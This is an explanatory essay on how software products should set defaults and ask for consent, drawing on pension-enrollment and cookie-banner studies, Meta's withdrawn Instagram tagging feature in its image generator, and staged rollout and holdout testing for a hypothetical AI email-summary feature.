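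*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared two groups of new employees at a company that offered a retirement savings plan. About 2,200 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 had to choose whether to join, while about 2,300 hired in the same months of 1998 had to call to join. After three months, 69% of those who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. Those who had to call took 30 months to reach 69%.

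Most of the missing 28% therefore wanted the pension but hadn't got round to joining, which is another reason not to treat low opt-in uptake as rejection. The deadline did not seem to make people careless, since they chose savings rates close to those that similar employees reached after 30 months.

The company did not assign employees to the two systems at random, and it made other changes at the same time, such as adding investment funds and letting employees borrow from their pensions. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the true effect of forced choice was larger than 28 points. They could not separate the effect of forced choice from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone line.

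Reminding people about a setting may not have the same effect as asking them to choose. Carroll and colleagues also looked at a survey about retirement saving that researchers had posted to 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's plan. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3% joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer. The 3.3% is only four people, so the evidence is weak, but it does not suggest that making people think about a setting is enough to make them change it.

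Carroll and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when to force a choice. In the model, asking works better when people want different things and tend to put decisions off. A default is better when most people want the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows more than they do. For instance, the researchers would ask employees how much they want to save but give them a default investment fund.

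Knowledge about software is similarly divided. People know whether they want email summaries, so a company can usefully ask them. They can't judge whether the feature is secure, so a "yes" doesn't show that it is safe. The company knows more about the feature's security, but the model assumes that whoever sets the default wants the best for the people affected, which may not be true of a company that profits from wider use.

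### Consent fatigue and cookie banners

Software can ask people to make a choice every day, far more often than a pension form, which they see once per job. Cookie banners show how people respond to such frequent requests. In a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 76% said the banners annoyed them. 24% said they accept all cookies, 21% reject all and 33% customise their choices.

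In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 American users install a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners and passed on people's choices to websites where it could. It showed six banner designs, assigned at random. On the neutral design, which showed every option equally, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time during a week of ordinary browsing and rejected them 14% of the time. They customised their choices only about 3% of the time, compared with 33% in the survey, though the two studies covered different people.

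The remaining 22% of the time, people closed the banner without choosing. Just over half of the participants thought that closing it meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat closing it as acceptance. A product that asks first should therefore leave the function off when someone closes the question, and say so on the screen. In the invented model, if 22% of people closed the question and everyone else chose correctly, the loss would be 1.77, still well below the loss from either default.

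Each neutral banner took an average of 7.34 seconds. Someone who visits 53 websites a week would spend about six and a half minutes on them, which Farronato and colleagues valued at $4.

The evidence on whether people tire of banners is mixed. People who saw one at most every ten minutes made much the same choices as people who saw one at most every hour. But participants became more likely to close banners over the week, and the researchers estimated that by the third day closing was more appealing than rejecting.

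Hiding an option had a much larger effect than changing the colour or order of options. When people had to open a settings menu to reject cookies, the rejection rate during ordinary browsing fell from 14% to about 5%. Offering "Yes" and "More options" is therefore a poor way to ask, because it hides the option to refuse.

Farronato and colleagues estimated that people would do best with one choice for the whole browser. They valued this at $3.70 a week more than the best design that asks on every site, mostly because it saves time. Compared with usual American practice, a single choice was worth $4.60 a week and a ban on manipulative banners $0.60. The size of the advantage depends on the model. In a May 2026 version, the benefit of browser-level controls was 2.5 times that of such a ban.

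These participants had agreed to let researchers record their browsing, so they may care less about privacy than most people. Cookies also matter less than private mail. Still, the results suggest asking once about each function, for the whole device or account, and keeping the answer after updates.

### Meta's image tool for Instagram

On 7 July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant. Users could tag a public Instagram account to put its owner into a new picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), this worked with any adult's public account. Owners received no notice when someone used their likeness, and had to opt out if they objected. They could also make their accounts private (Tubefilter, 2026).

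The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA asked Meta to get people's agreement first. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. On 10 July it withdrew the tagging function but kept the rest of Muse Image. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta wrote that it had meant to give people a creative tool and control over their public content, but that the function had "missed the mark" and was "no longer available". Some news reports described the function as paused.

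The function does badly on all four questions:

- A failure could be a humiliating false picture of a real person. Meta's filters might stop many of these, but users could download the pictures and share them anywhere, so withdrawing the function did not bring them back. Clara Fulks, a digital literacy consultant quoted in Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*, said Meta had not removed pictures that people had already made.
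- The harm fell on someone other than the user. The person in the picture might never have opened Meta AI, and an account can also contain photos of friends and children who had no setting of their own.
- The photos were already public, but the use was new. Someone who posts a holiday photo for others to see has not agreed to appear in a stranger's invented scene.
- Nobody outside Meta knows how many people wanted it. PPC Land noted that Meta did not say how many pictures people had made or how many accounts they had used.

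Tagging made it much easier to put someone's public photos into an image generator, and it implied that the account's owner had agreed. In Meta's favour, anyone could already save a public photo and upload it to another generator. The procedure would have kept the function off for each account until its owner turned it on, which is roughly what CAA wanted. Friends who enjoy putting each other in silly pictures could still have turned it on.

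The withdrawal may also have been incomplete. Fulks said that a wider setting allowing people to "remix" others' content was still on unless users opted out. Meta did not respond to Straight Arrow's request for comment, so Instagram users may want to check the setting themselves.

### Releasing a feature in stages

A company can still be wrong about a function that passes all four questions. Releasing it in stages limits the damage and lets the company measure it. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), Zhao, Liu and Deb describe a method they developed at Uber. In their example, a feature goes to 1% of users, then 5%, 20%, 50% and everyone, with a day at each stage. Until the last stage, the company compares the users who have the feature with an equally large random group who don't.

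Take the earlier invented service, with 50 million users who each see two summaries a day. Its release could have five parts.

The service gives summaries to a random 1% of users, or 500,000 people, and compares them with 500,000 users who don't get summaries. If 1% of people normally complain in a given period, about 163,000 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%, so the test is large enough to detect common problems. The first group would also get a million summaries a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once a day, but probably nobody would notice it.

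A company testing AI email summaries can decide in advance how many serious errors would make it switch the feature off. Reviewers check a sample of summaries against the original emails, with the users' permission. Suppose the company can accept a serious error in 1 of 10,000 summaries but not in 5 of 10,000. If reviewers check 20,000 summaries, they should expect about two errors at the acceptable rate and ten at the unacceptable one. Switching the feature off at the sixth error would catch an unacceptable error rate about 93% of the time and stop an acceptable version less than 2% of the time. If the company set the limit after seeing the errors, a team keen to launch could find a reason to excuse the sixth.

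A fixed limit like this suits one planned review, but a team that checks its figures every hour will eventually see an alarming difference by chance. Zhao and colleagues use a statistical test that allows for repeated checking, and their system can switch off a feature without waiting for a person to decide. They also give ten bad summaries in one inbox less weight than ten in different inboxes, because one person's results tend to be similar.

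**A notice with an off button at first use** should explain what the feature does and give "Keep on" and "Turn off" equal prominence. If 10,000 people see it and 20% turn the feature off, the true share among all users is probably within 0.8 percentage points of 20%. In the model with a harm of 10, the company should abandon the default if more than about 34% turn the feature off. It should keep a separate count of people who close the notice without choosing, because they have not given an opinion. If the feature reads new data, the notice has to appear before the reading starts, which amounts to asking first.

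**This test covers half of all users and runs for at least a week.** Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) explain in *SQR* how LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 experiments a year, uses small groups to limit harm and an even split to measure effects most precisely. Over the same period, comparing a 1% group with everyone else gives a margin of error about five times as wide as a 50% group does. A full week also captures people who use the product only occasionally. With 25 million people on each side, the invented service could detect a rise in complaints from 1% to 1.01%.

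The service then keeps a random 5% of users, or 2.5 million people, as a holdout group without the feature for more than a month. The test runs this long because some effects fade as people get used to a change, while others, such as people leaving the service, take time to appear. With a holdout group this large, the service could detect a fall from 90% to 89.9% in the share of people still using it.

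Xu and colleagues warn that testing a feature on a small group for longer is not always safer. In their example, a feature reduces revenue by 1%. Giving it to 10% of users for two weeks would lose more money than giving it to 50% for two days, and only the two-day test would detect the loss. Their argument works for small, reversible losses. If a feature could leak a medical letter, the company has good reason to stay with the small group until reviewers have checked enough output, even if that delays the launch.

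Choosing users at random also doesn't protect people outside the group. If Meta had given its tagging function to 1% of users, those users could still have made pictures of anyone with a public account. To contain the harm, Meta would have had to limit whose photos the tool could use, for example by allowing only photos of volunteers.

Staged release is also weak against deliberate attacks, because an attacker may wait until everyone has the feature. A month without incidents in the small group is little evidence that the assistant can resist prompt injection. The company has to test that resistance separately before the first stage.
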